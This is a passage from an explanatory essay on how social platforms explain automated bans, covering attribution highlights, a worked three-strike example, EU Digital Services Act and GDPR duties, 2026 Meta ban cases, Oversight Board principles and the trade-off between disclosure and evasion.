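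*Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) compared the two kinds of evidence on 2,432 Twitter accounts. A classifier that used only profile and history data, such as account age and follower counts, wrongly flagged 3.4% of the human accounts in the test, compared with 13.0% for one that used only the text of a post and the profile description. In a combined model, the 12 most important features all came from the profile and history data, with account age first. Katyal measured importance with a method that describes the model as a whole, so the ranking doesn't show why the model flagged any particular account.

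Even a 3.4% false positive rate can be too high for automatic bans. The history classifier caught 88.2% of the bots in a dataset that was 43% bots. If only 5% of a platform's accounts were bots, the classifier would correctly flag about 44 bots and wrongly flag about 32 people per 1,000 accounts, so about two in five flags would be wrong. Katyal advises operators to send flags to human reviewers rather than act on them automatically.

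Account age is useful for detecting bots because an operator can't change it, except by buying an old account. An honest newcomer can't change it either, so "Your account is too new" may be a faithful explanation and still give that person nothing to correct.

These explanations are better suited to investigators, who can look further into a case. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) describes a system that finds unusual behaviour by splitting the data at random until each record stands alone, which takes fewer splits for unusual records. SHAP divides the resulting score among the features, and investigators see the ten largest contributions. In one case these included a suspicious browser and an identifier that was unlikely to belong to the user's IP address. Both are good leads, but they show only that the user was unusual, not that the user broke a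 rule.

### Three strikes and one word

Suppose a platform gives an account a strike for every post that scores 0.5 or more, and suspends the account at three strikes. Three of an account's 40 posts score 0.55, 0.62 and 0.91, so the platform suspends it.

The first two flagged posts contain the same identity term, which appears in none of the other 38 posts. Masking it lowers the two posts' scores to 0.42 and 0.46. Without the term, the account would have had one strike and no suspension. Yet the term's average occlusion attribution score over all 40 posts is only (0.13 + 0.16) / 40, or about 0.007.

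The table compares it with two other words. "Lol" appears in 30 unflagged posts and adds 0.03 to the score of each. An insult appears only in the third flagged post, where masking it lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.31.

| Masked word | Average attribution over 40 posts | Strikes left |
|---|---|---|
| Identity term | 0.007 | 1 |
| "Lol" | 0.023 | 3 |
| Insult | 0.015 | 2 |

A platform that explained the suspension by average attribution would put "lol" first, although it caused no strikes, and the identity term last, although two of the three strikes depended on it. The average spreads the term's effect over 38 posts that don't contain it. It also doesn't account for the threshold, even though a contribution of 0.13 matters a great deal in a post that scores 0.55 and not at all in one that scores 0.20.

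Explaining the suspension post by post avoids the dilution. If the three flagged posts are the players in a SHAP calculation and the outcome is 1 for a suspension and 0 otherwise, each post gets a value of one third. The post that scored 0.55 correctly counts as much as the one that scored 0.91, because both had the same effect under this rule.

However, removing any one strike would have prevented the suspension, so masking the insult clears the account too. The calculation shows only what the suspension depended on, so someone has to read the posts to judge whether the suspension was fair. If the first two posts mention a group harmlessly, both strikes are mistakes and the suspension should end. If they attack the group, the strikes are deserved even if the classifier reacted to the wrong word.

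The answer also depends on the rest of the account's history. If the account had two more strikes from posts that don't contain the term, it would still have three after masking, and the suspension would stand. A useful explanation would therefore list every strike with its date, rule, score and threshold, and mark the strikes that disappear when the term is masked. The platform should rescore every post that contains the term, including unflagged ones, because masking a word can also raise a score.

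An auditor with access to many accounts could repeat this and report what share of suspensions depends on each identity term. The auditor would learn much more about the harm to users from that share than from the term's average attribution score.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers suspensions explicitly. Under Article 17, a service that suspends an account over illegal content or a breach of its terms must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement has to include:

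- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
- any use of automated means to find the content or make the decision
- the law or contract term that the platform relied on, and why the content breaches it
- the ways to challenge the decision

The reasons must be as precise as the circumstances reasonably allow, and must let the user challenge the decision effectively. In the invented case, "you broke our rules three times" would surely not be enough. The platform would have to identify the rule and explain why the posts broke it, but it wouldn't have to publish the scores or highlight any words.

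Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which may not be made solely by automated means. Small companies are mostly exempt.

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors check whether the platform meets its obligations under the Act, and the platform must give them the data they need. They could use that access to test highlights or rerun suspensions with identity terms masked, but the Article doesn't require either.

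Article 23 is more directly relevant to the 40 posts. It requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, for a reasonable time and after a warning. The platform has to consider both the number of illegal posts and their share of the user's total. Three illegal posts in 40 is 7.5%, and one is 2.5%. The Article doesn't cover posts that only break a platform's own rules, so a simple three-strike limit remains possible for those.

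Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) separately covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If the decision is allowed under a contract or with consent, the person can ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the result. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Losing an account that supports a business is probably significant enough, but losing a rarely used one might not be. Article 22 wouldn't apply if a moderator properly reviewed each strike, because the decision wouldn't be solely automated.

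In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what that information has to contain. A woman couldn't get a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The company that assessed her sent her a score that suggested very good credit, although its actual assessment had led to the refusal.

The Court ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" comes close to a legal requirement that highlights be faithful. A convincing highlight on a slur would not meet that requirement if the classifier's decision was really based on the user's dialect.

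The explanation also has to be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough. A table of SHAP scores could fail for the same reason. The Court suggested that, for profiling like the credit assessment, a national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. "Without this word, two of your three strikes would not have happened" is such an explanation, and it comes from masking the word and rescoring, without attribution scores.

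None of these provisions requires a highlight. The GDPR's preamble mentions visualisation "where appropriate", so a platform may use highlights. But a highlight alone would not satisfy the Digital Services Act, because it doesn't identify the rule or explain why the post broke it.

The ruling also requires a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data to give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever trade secrets were at stake. The requirement could matter a great deal for systems like Facebook's. Their features describe a user's friends, so a full explanation of one person's ban would contain information about people who had no part in the dispute.

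### The Meta bans of 2026

In March 2026, Camille Hanson learned that Meta had flagged her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion. She and her husband used the accounts, which had nearly a million followers, to run an English-teaching business from Portugal. Drawing on a New York Times investigation, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta accused her of fraud and deception, rejected her appeal a week later and told her that she could not ask for another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person handle appeals.

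Constantin describes Hanson's appeal as automated. If no qualified person supervised it, it would be very hard to reconcile with Article 20.

Meta replied that its new moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and catch 10% more violations. It also pointed out that its older tools had made all five bans the Times asked about. That is a fair answer to the charge that the new tools made those mistakes. But the AI enforcement plan Meta announced in March also covered appeals, and months later the company laid off thousands of people, including some who had judged violations and appeals.

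The 13% is a relative figure, so the number of wrongly banned people depends on how many decisions the tools make. Suppose staff made 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. The tools would make 87 in the same 1,000, but more than 100 if they made over about 1,150 decisions. The figure also doesn't separate wrongful bans from missed violations, which have very different consequences, so a tool could make fewer mistakes overall and still ban more innocent users.

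A lower error rate also wouldn't help the people affected by the remaining mistakes, who need a way to show that their case is one of them. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. She sent Meta identity documents and complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, but got the accounts back only after the Times intervened. If the hackers posted such material, a heat map on it could have been entirely accurate, because the mistake was about who had posted it.

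### The Oversight Board's concerns

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, published its first ruling on a permanent ban in June 2026. *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* upheld the ban of an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of the account's posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. Meta acted on them only after she had complained to employees she knew.

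The Board agreed with the ban but criticised how Meta bans accounts in general. It found the rules hard to follow and in one place contradictory, since 30-day posting restrictions follow five strikes on one of Meta's pages and ten on another. Meta also told the Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. The main step before a permanent ban is to block the user from live broadcasting, a feature many people never use. Meta had imposed that restriction on this account ten times.

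More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Many came from people who didn't understand why Meta had banned them or who thought the reason was wrong, including some whom Meta had accused of posting child exploitation material. Some reported that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The comments show what banned users feel they are missing, but not how often Meta makes mistakes, because people with a grievance are more likely to write in.

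The Board said that all platforms should tell users which rule they broke and what part automation played, keep this information available after a ban, and let users give written reasons for an appeal. It also said that running an appeal through the same automated process with the same inputs doesn't count as an effective review, and that borderline cases should have priority for human review. The Board did not ask for highlights in any of these principles, which are guiding principles and not formal recommendations to Meta because the case was a pilot.

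No platform is publicly known to show banned users a highlight of what drove the classifier's score. The evidence is firmest for Meta, which says that a banned user who tries to log in is told that the account is disabled and whether another review is possible. Warnings sent before a ban include a link to the policy the user broke. A smaller service may use highlights without having written about it, and platforms may show them to their own staff.

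### What a highlight leaves out

In the Board's case, Meta removed another of the account's posts for a sexual insult against the same journalist, under its rule on bullying. It removed a fourth for an anti-gay slur against politicians, under its rule on hateful conduct. A highlight could correctly mark one offensive word in each post, but the marks would look the same and so wouldn't show which rule Meta applied.

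For the posts with the bullseye, a heat map might mark the journalist's face and the target over it, which would help a reviewer find the threat. It couldn't show why the Board considered the threat credible, which depended partly on what the journalist reported about the man, including offline stalking. The Board also considered whether the posts had enough public interest to stay up, whether the threat was only figurative, and how the user had responded to earlier strikes. A heat map couldn't show these considerations either, because it only marks parts of the image.

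A platform could show a written reason beside the highlight, but this would require separate checks that the highlight matches what the classifier used and that the written reason matches what the platform decided.

### Disclosure and evasion

Users can challenge a mistake only if they know what it was. In the three-strike example, the user could easily explain that two posts mentioned a group harmlessly, but might never guess that the platform had misread them. Disclosure also helps outsiders, because a civil-society group without access to the classifier could notice if hundreds of suspended users received highlights on the same identity term.

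The main objection to showing users these highlights is that people who want to break the rules would learn to avoid detection. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, a public comment from October 2026 by a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, describes an AI-generated Instagram video that celebrated the Holocaust. The video used a juice-box emoji to stand for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A highlight on the group's name in an earlier post would have shown the author what to replace.

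Persistent attackers can learn much of what a highlight reveals without seeing one. They can post versions of a text with different words removed and see which ones survive, which is occlusion with real posts. Xu, Goossen and colleagues note that attackers can adapt, sometimes quickly, to a classifier's actions. But a 20-word post might take 20 attempts, each of which could lead to a strike, while a highlight would reveal similar information at once. Disclosure therefore makes evasion easier.

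How much an explanation helps bot operators evade detection depends on the feature it reveals. Katyal rewrote bots' tweets so that their links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters looked more like those in human tweets. The chance that the text-only classifier ranked a random bot above a random human fell from 84% to 79%. The history classifier stayed at 98%, because rewriting a tweet doesn't make an account older. Katyal admits that a published list of useful features could guide bot operators, but considers the risk acceptable because earlier papers had listed the features and operators already buy old accounts.

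When a post is flagged as hate speech, highlighting a slur may lead the user to delete it and keep the argument, which brings the post into line with the platform's rule. It may also lead the user to replace the slur with a coded version, which makes moderation harder. A platform can't know in advance which will happen, but it has a much better case for showing highlights to someone with one borderline post than to the operator of a thousand fake accounts.

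EU law already makes part of this distinction. The Digital Services Act exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content from the duty to give reasons, so a spam network can't demand an explanation for every post. In other cases, if a platform can show that its detection features are trade secrets, the procedure from the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling could let a regulator or court examine them in private while the user gets a simpler explanation.

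Under a sensible policy, platforms would tell every suspended user, except in such spam cases, which posts counted against them, which rule each post broke and whether software made the decision. During an appeal, the reviewer could mask the suspect words, rescore the posts and tell the user if a strike depended on a harmless term. Features drawn from an account's friends, browser or connection are better shown only to reviewers and regulators, because attackers would gain more from them and they may expose other people. The risk of evasion is a poor reason, though, for refusing to tell users which post led to their suspension.
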